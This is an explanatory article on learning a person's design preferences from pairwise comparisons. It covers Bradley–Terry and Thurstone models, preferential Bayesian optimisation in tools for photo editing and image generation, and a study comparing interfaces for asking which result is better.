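# Learning a person's design preferences from pairwise comparisons, and the gap between the predicted and the real favourite

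## How choices between two designs become a predicted favourite

Preference learning from pairwise comparisons is a way to find the design a person likes best by repeatedly showing them two designs and asking which they prefer. Software fits a statistical model to the answers and uses it to score every design, including those the person has never compared. Researchers have applied the method to car bodies, laptops, fonts and computer animations, and some image generators use it to tailor pictures to an individual user's taste.

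Suppose someone has 100 drafts of a poster and wants to print one. Comparing every pair takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 questions, or nearly seven hours at five seconds each. A knockout tournament takes 99, because each answer eliminates one draft and 99 must be eliminated. Without other information about the drafts, 99 is also the minimum, since a draft that has never lost could still be the best.

However, the knockout is reliable only if every answer is right. With 100 drafts, the best one has to win six or seven comparisons in a row. If the person picks it three times in four against each rival, it wins the knockout with a probability of 18% (six rounds) or 13% (seven). If they pick it nine times in ten, the probability is still only about 50%. A complete ranking needs even more answers than a knockout. Each answer can at best halve the number of possible orders, so ranking 100 drafts takes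 at least 525 answers, even from someone who never makes a mistake. Practical tools have far fewer answers than there are pairs, and some of those answers are wrong, so they need a model.

### Why not ask for ratings?

Rating each draft once, say from 0 to 100, would take only 100 questions, but it requires a numerical scale, which comparisons do not. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that people use such scales differently from one another, that one person's use of a scale drifts over time, and that early examples anchor it. For example, someone who gives a decent first poster 90 has little room left to rate better ones higher.

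For *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each participant to compare items in pairs or give each item a number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher number. Direct comparisons had a lower error rate in all seven tasks and took less time. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for those derived from numbers.

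The gap was much smaller, 29% against 31%, when people judged taglines for a product, the task closest to choosing a poster. Taglines have no right answer, so "error" here meant disagreement between answers, which need not mean that anyone was mistaken. The time saved looks like the firmer result. The comparisons took a median of 251 seconds, and the ratings took 342.

Comparisons may also draw on a somewhat different judgement from ratings. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) tested direct comparisons against ratings converted into comparisons in six crowdsourced experiments. The statistical evidence of a difference was stronger in the more subjective tasks, including the one on taglines, though the experiments had different numbers of answers, so the strength of the evidence is only a rough guide to the size of the difference. This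 pattern fits Shah and colleagues' explanation of their own results, which is that people do not compare two things by rating each and then subtracting.

A comparison yields only one bit of information, whereas a rating can take a hundred values. Shah and colleagues found that the estimation error shrinks at the same rate under both methods as answers accumulate, so comparisons do better overall whenever their noise is low enough. They recommend measuring the noise beforehand on a few items with known answers, but no such items exist for matters of taste.

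### From noisy answers to utilities

Utility is a number standing for how much a person likes a design. Nobody observes it directly. A random-utility model connects it to the answers by supposing that random noise shifts the appeal of each design a little every time the person looks, and that the person picks whichever design comes out higher at that moment. The person picks A over B when

u_A + e_A > u_B + e_B

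where u is the utility and e the noise.

The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the observation that the same person gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He had in mind shades of grey, weights, handwriting specimens and children's drawings. His general formula lets the noise differ in size from one item to the next, and lets the noise on two items move together, as when a generous mood improves both. His simplest version drops both complications. The noise on every design then follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve of the same width σ, and

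P(A over B) = Φ( (u_A − u_B) / (σ√2) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The √2 comes from combining two independent sources of noise.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses the logistic function in place of the normal curve:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered independently. It also gives a possible origin for each of the two curves. If a person's impression of a design is the average of many small stimuli, the noise tends towards a normal curve, which gives Thurstone's model. If the impression comes from the strongest stimulus alone, the noise tends towards another family of curves, most notably the Gumbel distribution,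 which gives the Bradley–Terry model.

The choice between them rarely matters much. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives the difference in utility as the logarithm of the odds:

u_A − u_B = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If A beats B three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the estimated difference is ln 3, about 1.10. For the same answers, Thurstone's formula gives about 0.95, in units of σ. If B also beats a third draft, C, three times in four, the two differences add up to 2.20 under Bradley–Terry, so the odds of A over C are 9 to 1 and A should win 90% of the time. Thurstone's version predicts 91%. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit real data very similarly.

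The model predicts the choice between A and C in this example even though nobody compared them, so it needs fewer questions. It makes this prediction by assuming that one number per design is enough to describe a person's preferences, and therefore cannot represent circular answers (A over B, B over C, C over A) or a person who cannot decide.

Three wins in four also means little if it comes from only four questions. Someone with no preference would pick A at least three times out of four 31% of the time. If A wins all four, the best-fitting difference in utility is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that prevents this: however the designs are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. A short session with one person will often not meet this condition. Software can keep the estimates finite by using a prior, a starting assumption about how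 widely utilities vary, but the early scores then depend heavily on that assumption.

### What the answers cannot reveal

The formulas contain only the difference u_A − u_B, so adding 5 to the utility of all 100 posters changes none of the predicted answers. The zero point is therefore a convention; Shah and colleagues, for example, make the utilities sum to zero. Someone who loves all the drafts and someone who would be embarrassed to hang any of them can give identical answers, so comparisons can identify a person's favourite without showing whether they like it.

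The comparisons also have to connect all the designs. If the person compares photographic posters only with each other and typographic posters only with each other, the answers can't be used to rank any photographic poster against a typographic one.

Strength of preference is harder still to pin down, because it looks the same as care in answering. Put a consistency factor α into the Bradley–Terry formula, so that it reads

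P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(u_A − u_B))

with a large α for a careful chooser and a small α for a careless one. A win rate of 75% then fits a difference of 1.10 with α = 1, and it fits a difference of 2.20 with α = ½ equally well. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, show that choice data determine only the product of the two. They were objecting to other researchers' attempts to separate variation in consistency from variation in taste across a population. In their view the better fit of those models came from more flexible distributions. They do allow that the separation should be possible with a further source of evidence, such as a separate set of measurements alongside the choices.

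This does not affect the ranking of one person's posters, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. But it does matter when someone interprets the size of a gap between utilities as strength of feeling. A gap of 2.20 for one user and 1.10 for another does not mean that the first user cares twice as much.

The order itself can be wrong if some designs are harder to judge than others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) imagined two handwriting specimens of equal average merit, one easy to judge and the other ambiguous. Against a weaker third specimen, the easy one might win 90 or 95% of the time and the ambiguous one only 70 or 80%. A model that assumes equal noise and is fitted only to those answers would wrongly score the ambiguous specimen lower. It could also underrate an odd poster that someone finds brilliant one day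 and silly the next.

### The loop

Interactive tools ask their questions in rounds, so that earlier answers can guide later questions. Each round has four steps:

1. Show: the tool puts two or more designs in front of the person.
2. Compare: the person picks the one they prefer. A pick from four designs counts as three comparisons, one against each design left behind.
3. Fit: the software re-estimates the model from all the answers so far.
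4. Choose or generate: the software uses the model to select existing designs or create new ones. It shows these in the next round or, at the end, hands over the design with the highest score.

*Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) follows this pattern using preferential Bayesian optimisation, which estimates a person's utility for each design and the uncertainty of that estimate, then uses both to choose which designs to show next.

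Step four varies considerably between tools. In *A Scalable Preference Elicitation Algorithm Using Group Generalized Binary Search*, Ren and Scott (2013) worked with a fixed set of 48 laptops, which makes 1,128 possible pairs. They described each laptop by its screen size, storage, input type, processor, battery and price, and assumed that utility is a weighted sum of these features and a few combinations of them. An answer about one pair therefore gives information about all 48 laptops, because it rules out some possible weightings and every laptop that would rank first only under those weightings. Their algorithm looks for questions that split the remaining possibilities roughly in half. It can ask fewer questions because it makes strong assumptions. It treats every answer as free of noise, and Ren and Scott warn that it may settle on the wrong laptop if the person's real utility does not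 have the assumed form.

Other tools create new designs during the session. *Design Preference Elicitation* (Ren and Papalambros, 2011) describes the outside of a car with 33 adjustable variables. In each round, the person sees eight cars and marks the ones they like. The software estimates a boundary between liked and disliked shapes, rather than fitting a utility, and creates new cars along that boundary to show beside the current favourites. In a demonstration, the two researchers played the user and aimed for a Nissan 350Z. After twelve rounds, they had a car with much of the 350Z's character but a different style of headlight. This is encouraging for so few answers, but the test was an easy one because the developers supplied the answers themselves.

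Midjourney, which makes an image generator, asked users in its *V7 Rating Party* to pick the more beautiful of two images, or skip the pair if unsure. Its *Personalization* page describes how the system can use such choices to generate images. In one update, Midjourney gave the minimum as 40 ratings and said it expected a user's profile to be fairly stable by 200.

A buyer who doubts the predicted favourite among 48 laptops can look through the other 47. When a generator produces the designs, there is no fixed list to look through, and the design with the highest predicted score may be unlike anything the person has judged.

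### The predicted favourite and the true preference

A preference model is any model that is fitted to comparisons and predicts which design a person or a crowd will prefer. The predicted favourite is the design the model scores highest. The true preference is what the person would choose, and still stand by, after seeing and using the designs. Researchers disagree about whether people have a true preference before they are asked.

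Only a simulation gives direct access to both the predicted and the real favourite. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (2021) uses simulated users whose true preferences the researchers set themselves, so they can watch the estimates approach those preferences. Real users' true preferences are not available for comparison, so Ren and Scott used a stand-in. They asked each subject to pick a favourite from the full list of laptops before the comparisons began, and checked the result against that pick. This is a sensible check, but the pick is one more choice by the same person, made from a list before using any of the laptops. Thurstone had already accepted in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that a judgement of this kind has no objective criterion of correctness.

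The predicted favourite can differ from the real one because the person's choices may not reflect what they want. It can also differ because the model scores some designs wrongly, and picking the design with the highest score favours those it scores too high.

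## Choosing a look from a gallery: photo editing and image generation

Photo-editing software usually controls colour with sliders for settings such as brightness, contrast and the tint of the shadows. The sliders interact, so people who don't know them well have to try many combinations to find out what a photo could look like. Twelve sliders with ten positions each give a trillion combinations. But most people can say which of two versions of a photo they prefer.

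Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020), in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, built a tool that searches the combinations by asking for choices of this kind. It uses preferential Bayesian optimisation, which they trace to a 2007 paper by Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh. Brochu's group wanted to help people choose how a material looks in computer graphics, such as how glossy it is. They combined a statistical model of preferences with Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding the best setting when each trial demands a lot, in this case of the person's time and patience. Their method showed two images at a time, the best so far and a challenger picked by the software, and asked which was better. Sequential Gallery keeps this loop but has the person choose from many more images in each round.

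### Estimating the utility of every setting

The prior in preferential Bayesian optimisation is usually a Gaussian process. It gives the utility of each setting a normal distribution, whose mean is the best estimate and whose standard deviation measures the uncertainty. The correlation between the utilities of two settings depends on how far apart their slider positions are. It is close to 0 for very different settings and close to 1 for nearly identical ones, so evidence about one of two nearly identical settings is also evidence about the other.

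At the start, the model predicts the same liking for every setting, with equal uncertainty. Sequential Gallery gives each slider its own distance scale and re-estimates it after every answer. The software can therefore learn that a small change in brightness affects how much this person likes the result more than the same change in the tint of the shadows.

The model also needs a likelihood, which is the probability of each possible answer given the utilities. For a choice between two designs, a common option is the probit likelihood, which is the formula from Thurstone's simplest model. When the person picks one design from several, Koyama and colleagues use an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of picking design i out of m designs is

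P(i) = e^(u_i) / ( e^(u_1) + e^(u_2) + … + e^(u_m) )

If one of four designs has a utility of 1 and the others have 0, the person picks it 48% of the time.

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the answers to give a posterior, the updated description of the utilities. An answer reveals only which of two designs the person chose, so the updated curves are slightly lopsided and hard to calculate with. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard remedy, the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable set of utilities and fits normal curves around it. The software then applies an acquisition function to these curves to choose the next question, and the cycle repeats.

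### What one answer changes

A person compares two versions of a photo. A is cool and bluish, and B is almost black and white. Their slider settings are far apart, so the correlation between their utilities is 0. Each utility has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise on each also has a variance of 1. The person picks A.

Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, give an exact formula for how one answer changes the mean utility of any design X, provided the curves were normal beforehand. With noise of variance σ² on each design, it becomes

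change in mean of X = [ φ(τ) / Φ(τ) ] × Cov(u_X, u_A − u_B) / S

where S = √( Var(u_A − u_B) + 2σ² ) and τ = (mean of A − mean of B) / S.

S is the total spread in the comparison, which comes from uncertainty about the utilities and from noise. τ measures how strongly, before the person answered, the model predicted they would choose A. φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point.

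In this example, Var(u_A − u_B) is 2 and the noise adds another 2, so S = √4 = 2. A and B started with equal means, so τ = 0 and the first factor is 0.399 / 0.5, or about 0.80. The covariance is 1 for A and −1 for B, so A's mean rises to 0.40 and B's falls to −0.40.

C is a slightly brighter bluish version that the person has not seen. It has a correlation of 0.8 with A and none with B, so its covariance is 0.8 and its mean rises to +0.32. The model now gives C a 65% chance of beating B.

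One answer still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the person saw A and B again, the model would give only a two-in-three chance of the same choice. The standard deviation of A's utility has fallen only from 1 to about 0.92.

An unexpected answer has a larger effect. If the model gives A an 84% chance of winning (τ = 1), the first factor is 0.29 when A wins and 1.53, about five times as large, when B wins. This helps the software correct wrong estimates, but it also means that a careless click against a strong favourite does more harm than one between closely matched options.

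C's rise depends entirely on the assumption that similar slider positions have similar appeal. This is reasonable for small changes in brightness, but it fails if the person liked A for a particular effect, such as a sky that looks like dusk, and the extra brightness removes that effect.

### Choosing the next question

The software could now show designs with high mean utility, to refine what already looks good (exploitation), or designs whose utility is very uncertain, in case one of them turns out better (exploration). With only exploitation, it can settle too early on one kind of design, but exploration alone uses up the person's patience on designs they are unlikely to want.

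The 2007 method and Sequential Gallery both balance the two with an acquisition function called expected improvement. It is the average amount by which a design would beat the current best, counting zero whenever the design falls short:

EI(X) = E[ max(u_X − mean of current best, 0) ]

After the answer above, A is the current best, with a mean of 0.40. Suppose there is also a warm, golden version, D, which is unrelated to the others and still has a mean of 0. If we treat the updated curves as normal, C's expected improvement is 0.34 and D's is 0.23, so C becomes the challenger and the person has to choose between two bluish photos.

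That may not be the most useful question. A and C are so alike that their utilities tend to rise and fall together, and the better of the two is probably only a little better. EUBO, which stands for the expected utility of the best option, avoids this problem by scoring the pair as a whole:

EUBO(A, B) = E[ max(u_A, u_B) ]

EUBO selects the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. In the example, A with C scores 0.61 and A with D scores 0.76, so EUBO shows A with D, the golden version. D has a lower mean than C, but it could be good even if A is not.

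Lin and colleagues developed EUBO as a shortcut to another acquisition function, the knowledge gradient, which is the expected rise in the highest mean utility after the person answers a question. In the example, every mean was 0 before the first question. The winner's mean would rise to 0.40 whether the person chose A or B, so the question's knowledge gradient was 0.40. If the person's answers had been free of noise, it would have been 0.56, which is also the question's EUBO score.

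Lin and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this match by proving that, without noise, a pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest knowledge gradient. They also proved that, with noise, the pair EUBO selects is worth at most 0.43σ less than the best question would be worth without noise. This guarantee is weak when answers are as noisy as in the example, where the lower bound is only 0.13 and the actual value is 0.40.

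Wu and Gardner later showed how to compute the knowledge gradient for a pair exactly from the update formula, once the software has approximated the earlier posterior with normal curves. They tested it on six mathematical functions representing a person's utility, with two to seven adjustable variables. At each stage they measured the gap in true utility between the real favourite and the predicted one. When simulated users gave the wrong answer in 10% of comparisons between designs from the top 1%, the knowledge gradient ended with a smaller gap than every alternative on all but one function. It was also competitive when the error rate rose to 30%.

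These sessions had 108 to 128 questions each, and a version of expected improvement not designed for comparisons did about as well as EUBO. Someone who answers ten or twenty questions might not notice which of these acquisition functions the software uses.

The functions do lead to different questions, however. In one test with two variables, EUBO's pairs eventually clustered around the estimated best design. The knowledge gradient placed its pairs on either side of that point because it allowed for noise, which makes answers about near-identical designs almost random. The simulated answers contained no noise, so allowing for it was unnecessary. EUBO finished very slightly ahead, with a gap of 0.0182 against 0.0191.

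### A plane of photos instead of a pair

A choice between two photos gives the model little to work with, however well the software picks them. In 2017, Koyama and several co-authors replaced the pair with a single slider running from the current best to the setting with the highest expected improvement. The user moved it to the best point in between. Sequential Gallery extends this line to a flat plane. In the photo-editing version, a round goes as follows:

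1. The software lays a diamond-shaped plane through the space of twelve sliders, with the current best at its centre. One corner is the setting with the highest expected improvement, and the opposite corner normally lies the same distance away in the other direction.
2. It places the remaining two corners at right angles to this line, in the direction that gives the highest average expected improvement across 25 points on the plane.
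3. It displays the plane as a grid of five by five photos. The user clicks the best one, and the grid zooms in on a quarter of the area around it. The round ends after four clicks.
4. The software records that the final photo beat the centre and the four corners, and updates the model.

In the first round, the software has no answers from the user yet, so it picks a direction at random. The plane is flat so that the sliders change at a steady rate across the grid, which helps people see what each direction does. The user may look at about 100 thumbnails in a round, but the model uses only five comparisons to save computing time.

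The earlier method's line lies inside the plane, so the best photo on the plane is at least as good as the best one on the line. But the user may not find the plane's best photo, because a first click in the wrong part of the grid narrows the view before they have seen the finer variations elsewhere.

Koyama and colleagues compared plane search with line search on simulated users with known utilities. They used two utility functions, a smooth hill in 5 and 15 dimensions and a much harder curved ridge in 10 and 20 dimensions, and ran each method 50 times on each function. Plane search came significantly closer to the best possible design than line search did, regardless of the number of rounds.

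They also compared their planes with randomly oriented ones to check whether the acquisition function helped. It made no significant difference at first. On the hill, the difference took more than 1 round to become significant in 5 dimensions and more than 6 in 15 dimensions. On the ridge, it took more than 4 rounds in 10 dimensions and more than 10 in 20. When the difference first became significant, a run with chosen planes beat a run with random ones between 69% and 80% of the time.

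These delays matter because real users were satisfied quickly. In a user study, five students and a researcher each edited two photos as if for Facebook or Instagram. They completed 15 rounds per photo and pressed a button when they were satisfied, which happened in 11 of the 12 tasks, after an average of 5.36 rounds. At 14.8 seconds a round, that is about 80 seconds. In the remaining task, the participant had been happy with the original photo.

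In the simulations with 10 and 15 dimensions, which are close to the tool's twelve sliders, the acquisition function needed about this many rounds to show any benefit. Much of the participants' quick success may therefore have come from the grid, and less from how the software chose the planes. This comparison is rough, since a person's taste in photos may be easier or harder to search than the test functions.

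Participants gave an average of 5.83 out of 7 to the statement that they could find satisfactory results, and 6.50 to the statement that the grid gave them inspiration. The results are encouraging for beginners, but the study had no comparison group using ordinary sliders. Pressing the button shows only that a photo was good enough at that moment. One participant asked to see the original photo alongside the grid. Otherwise, users can keep picking the best photo on screen without knowing whether it is better than the original. The only self-described expert wanted to move the sliders directly as well as use the grid.

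Another participant reported choosing "based on criteria that I didn't have at the beginning". Koyama and colleagues see this as an advantage of the gallery, since the gallery encouraged the person to explore. But the change in criteria also conflicts with their model, which assumes that a person's utilities stay fixed and weights all answers equally. They acknowledge the problem and suggest letting users discard old answers.

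### Errors the gallery exposes, and errors it can miss

Every round tests the model's prediction, because the photo at the centre of each grid is the predicted favourite among the designs the person has already seen. If the model has overrated that photo, the person will probably click on a different one. That choice lowers the photo's score by more than usual, because the model had predicted it would win.

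This check covers less when the software can return a design that the person has never seen. Wu and Gardner define the predicted favourite in their tests as the design with the highest mean anywhere in the space, which may never have appeared in a question. Lin and colleagues handle the final choice more cautiously. Their method is for slow experiments with several measured outcomes, such as trials of different versions of a website. At the end, the decision-maker sees the results of all the designs that the software has tried, in a list that the model may have sorted, and picks one.

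Showing the predicted favourite doesn't help find designs that the model underrates. Suppose the golden version, D, is the person's real favourite, but the software keeps asking about bluish photos. D is unrelated to them, so its covariance in the update formula is 0 and its mean stays at 0, however many answers the person gives. The person can answer honestly every time, and the model can predict most of the answers correctly, without D ever appearing. The person has no reason to complain, because they don't know about D.

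Expected improvement offers some protection because it rises with uncertainty. Suppose the best bluish photo now has a mean of 1, and a close variant has a mean of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variant's expected improvement is 0.096. D, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, scores 0.083, so the next question is about another bluish photo. After a few more answers, the variant's standard deviation might fall to 0.2, which would lower its expected improvement to 0.057, and the software would ask about D.

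A user who is satisfied after five rounds may have left by then. The wide first view in each grid reduces this risk by showing 25 photos from across the plane, but a plane is a thin slice of a twelve-dimensional space. A tool could also reserve a few places for designs unlike anything the person has seen, but these would take some attention in every round, and most would be bad.

### From sliders to generated images

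The same approach works for any design that a moderate number of continuous controls can describe. Koyama and colleagues used it to model human bodies with ten controls, none of which has an obvious meaning. They matched a description of a character in *The Maltese Falcon* after seven rounds, and made a Spider-Man figure from memory after ten. For this task they used a three-by-three grid because details of the bodies were hard to see in smaller pictures. Their method can't handle discrete choices such as fonts or layouts, and they note that Bayesian optimisation generally performs poorly beyond about 20 dimensions.

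Image generators have far more dimensions than that. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called MultiBO. MultiBO is meant for a user who is trying to recreate a particular image, such as the street where they grew up, and has got as close as written prompts allow. The user may be unable to describe what is still wrong but can tell when a new image is closer.

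MultiBO works with Stable Diffusion XL, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it over 50 steps. During the first fifth of these steps, MultiBO shifts, scales, rotates, shears and bends the arrays of numbers used in self-attention, the part of the generator that relates each region of the picture to the others. It searches over the settings of these warps, which take the place of the colour sliders, because searching the noisy image directly would involve about 16,000 dimensions. MultiBO leaves the generator unchanged, whereas some other methods retrain it on the preferences of a crowd.

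In each round, the user sees four images and picks the one closest to the target, or several if they seem equally close. The software fits a Gaussian process to the choices and finds the setting with the highest expected improvement. It then generates four new images from settings between that point and the current best. It adds some random variation, mainly in the directions that most affect the predicted utility. A full session lasts 50 rounds.

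The target in the experiments was a specific existing image, so the results could be checked against it. Thirty outside volunteers picked the two images closest to the target from those that different methods had produced. MultiBO had a win rate of 71%, compared with 32% for a version that replaced the person with a computed measure of visual difference, and 16% for DEMON, an earlier method that also relies on a person's choices. With the volunteers' two picks ranked 1 and 2 and everything else ranked 3, MultiBO had an average rank of 1.31, and the computed version had 2.36.

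The computed measure, LPIPS, is lower for images that look more alike. MultiBO scored 0.55 when a person made the choices and 0.59 when they were made using LPIPS, although the automatic version had direct access to the target. Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that people notice things that such measures don't capture. That is plausible, but 50 rounds may also be too few for either version to get near its best possible score, in which case the difference could be due to chance. Both scores were far above the 0.20 reached by a method that steered the generator directly towards the target image.

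After 50 rounds, the LPIPS score was 0.68 with two images per round, 0.55 with four, 0.54 with six and 0.64 with ten. Rajagopalan and colleagues attribute the worse result with ten to less reliable choices. They also found that some sessions stalled short of the target once all the images on offer were about equally good or bad, because the answers then carried little information. Methods based on comparisons generally have this difficulty near the favourite, where the remaining differences are small and the answers are noisiest.

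The experiment shows that people's choices can guide a generator towards a known image, but not that they lead to an image the person likes. The volunteers judged only how close the result was to the target, and a person can steer an image towards a target they find ugly. The experiment also did not test users who have no clear image in mind or whose idea changes along the way. The participants in the Sequential Gallery study did follow their own taste, but there was no known favourite to compare their photos with. Neither study followed up to see whether users still liked the result.

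MultiBO starts over with each target, so a user who wants ten images may need ten long sessions. Midjourney's personalisation avoids this by building a profile from a user's choices between pairs of images. The profile then has to predict what the user will like for new subjects, which is harder than predicting the next image in a single session.

### Asking for fewer answers

Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, try to learn a user's taste with fewer questions. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of features of an image or its prompt, and they plan a whole set of questions before the user answers the first. They aim to estimate all the weights as precisely as possible, whereas EUBO and the knowledge gradient concentrate on finding the best design. Precise estimates of all the weights are useful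 when the software will go on to generate many different images. The method needed fewer questions than random selection in tests with simulated users, some of them played by the language model GPT-4.1-mini. It still needs testing with people, whose answers may not fit a weighted sum.

A system can also ask fewer questions by reusing answers from earlier users. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* adds this to Sequential Gallery in a system called Meta-PO. Meta-PO keeps a separate model for each earlier user and gives more weight to the models of users whose preferences resemble the current user's. These models have the most influence at the start and less as the current user answers more questions.

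Participants editing photos to fit a theme, such as "warm", took an average of 5.86 rounds to reach a look they were happy with when the system used data from earlier users, and 9.54 when it didn't. When the earlier users had worked on different themes, the average was 7.41 rounds according to the paper's introduction and 8 according to its abstract. For lighting in virtual reality, the number of rounds fell from 6.85 to 4.05 with earlier users' data.

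Participants also found the results more satisfying, so the time saved had no obvious drawback for them. But a faster session makes someone with unusual taste less likely to see the look they would like best. The first grids favour what earlier users liked, and a person who stops after four to six rounds has had little chance to steer the model away from those looks.

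## Six ways of asking which result is better

The tools in the previous section treat every pick as a preference. But people don't always have a clear preference, and a tool that requires a choice will record a pick anyway.

Some answers are intransitive, meaning they form a cycle. A person might pick a bluish photo over a golden one, the golden one over a grey one, and the grey one over the bluish one. Each photo then has one win and one loss, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same utility. It predicts a 50% chance for either photo in every pair, even if the person would give the same three answers tomorrow.

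A person can also be indifferent between two photos. If they have to choose, they pick one at random and the software records a win. In the previous section's worked example, a random pick would have changed the utilities just as much as a real preference did. Random picks cancel out if the tool asks the same question many times, but short sessions rarely repeat a question.

Being undecided is different from being indifferent. Suppose one photo has the better sky and the other has the better skin tones, and the person can't say which matters more. A small improvement to either photo would decide it for an indifferent person, but an undecided person might still not be able to choose. Economists call such preferences incomplete. A forced choice still records a win, and the winner may depend on which part of the photos the person looked at first.

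### The experiment

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested whether people get better results when the interface gives them more ways to answer. They wrote the paper in 2022 and posted it in October 2026. They compared six interfaces:

| Interface | What the person does | Ties allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating | Rates one result on a slider | No |
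| Pair | Picks the better of two results | Yes |
| Several ratings | Rates each of four results on its own slider | Yes |
| Strict ranking | Puts four results in order | No |
| Ranking with ties | Puts four results in order, with shared places if needed | Yes |
| Ranking with distances | Places four results on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", with gaps or shared places if needed | Yes |

All six also had an "I don't know" option, so even the pair interface was not a forced choice.

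The researchers recruited 635 people online and kept 360 of them, 30 for each combination of interface and task. Half worked on summaries of three news articles, and the other half adjusted the colours of three photos. The software varied four settings of a language model for the summaries and five colour controls for the photos. In the first four rounds, it used quasi-random settings spread evenly over the possibilities. From the fifth round on, an optimiser chose the settings and participants could stop whenever they were satisfied. Each task lasted at most 20 rounds.

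The researchers excluded people who gave inconsistent personal details, took part twice or answered too fast (under 3 seconds a round for summaries or 1 second for photos). These are sensible checks on online participants, but they helped remove 43% of the sample, and the last check selected people by speed, which was also an outcome of the experiment.

### Time, rounds and ties

The single rating did worst. In both tasks, participants who used it needed significantly more rounds than those who used pairs or several ratings. This agrees with the first section's case against ratings, although the single rating also used a different optimiser.

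The comparison between the pair and the ranking with distances is closer. The table below gives values for a typical participant, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical models and assuming the researchers recorded time in seconds.

| | Summaries, pair | Summaries, ranking with distances | Photos, pair | Photos, ranking with distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per round | 40 | 67 | 7 | 22 |
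| Rounds per task | 7.0 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Tied pairs per task | 1.8 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| Satisfaction (0–100) | 69 | 65 | 58 | 60 |

The ranking took longer per round than the pairs and did not save a significant number of rounds. Multiplying the first two rows gives about four and a half minutes of deciding per summary with pairs and seven and a half with the ranking. For photos, it gives just over one minute with pairs and just over three with the ranking.

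Ou and colleagues write that people were not significantly faster per item with pairs than with lists. Their results for summaries support this, but in the photo task people were significantly faster per photo with pairs.

Participants recorded many more ties with the ranking with distances than with the pair interface, partly because four results contain six pairs and so offer six chances of a tie per round. For summaries, roughly a quarter of comparisons were ties with the pair interface and a sixth with the ranking with distances. For photos, the shares were about 6% and a sixth. The ranking with ties is a fairer comparison because it also shows four results. It produced about 3 ties per summary task and 2 per photo task, compared with 7 and 9 for the ranking with distances, so the labelled scale seems to encourage people to report ties.

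Of the two rankings without distances, one allowed ties and the other was strict. In the summary task, people clicked "I don't know" about six times as often with the strict ranking. Some of them were probably indifferent and had no other way to say so. In the photo task, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. To distinguish indifferent people from undecided ones, a tool therefore needs to offer both a tie and "I don't know".

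### Does the ranking with distances give better results?

Ou and colleagues recommend lists when people will answer only a few questions, and pairs when quick decisions matter most. Among the lists, they prefer the ranking with distances. They argue that it conveys more information, lets people say how far apart the results are, and links one round to the next through a common scale.

Satisfaction scores did not differ significantly between the ranking with distances and the pair, for either summaries or photos. The score combined four questions, including whether the result matched the person's expectations and whether the AI had improved it in response to their feedback. The estimates come from the paper's mixed models, which allow for each participant having done three tasks, and they are imprecise. For summaries, they are compatible with anything from a 12-point advantage for the pair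 to a 3-point advantage for the ranking. For photos, the range is from 6 points for the pair to 10 for the ranking.

The only significant difference in the mixed models was between two lists in the summary task, where several ratings scored about 9 points below the ranking with distances (p = 0.024). The paper's text reports no differences, but its table shows this one. It was one of eight such comparisons with the recommended interface, so it could be due to chance.

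The text also claims that people were significantly more satisfied with lists than with pairs. This claim rests on separate tests of the pair against the ranking with ties. The difference was significant in both tasks, but according to the table, the ranking with ties did better for photos and the pair did better for summaries. For summaries, the text reports average scores of 74 for the ranking with ties and 64 for the pair, whereas the model estimates in the table are 59 and 69. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

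The main argument for the ranking with distances is its higher learned utility, which is the utility the optimiser estimates from a person's answers. Ou and colleagues report that the ranking with distances beat the pair and the other two rankings on this measure in both tasks. Their table supports this for photos. For summaries, it shows that the pair had a significantly higher learned utility, by 0.229, and that the three rankings did not differ significantly.

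Even a consistent advantage would be hard to interpret, because learned utility is the optimiser's own estimate of its success. A ranking of four results without ties gives six comparisons, while a pair gives only one. More comparisons can move the model's estimates further from their starting point, which can raise the top scores without the person liking those results any better. The pair and the rankings also used different versions of EUBO, one of the rules described in the previous section for choosing questions.

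People's own ratings are a more direct measure. The ranking with distances also produces ratings, because each place on its scale converts to a number from 0 to 100. In the photo task, these were significantly higher than the slider ratings in the other two rating interfaces. In the summary task, they were significantly higher than the single ratings but not than the several ratings. People may have liked the results more, or they may use a scale with labelled places differently from a plain slider.

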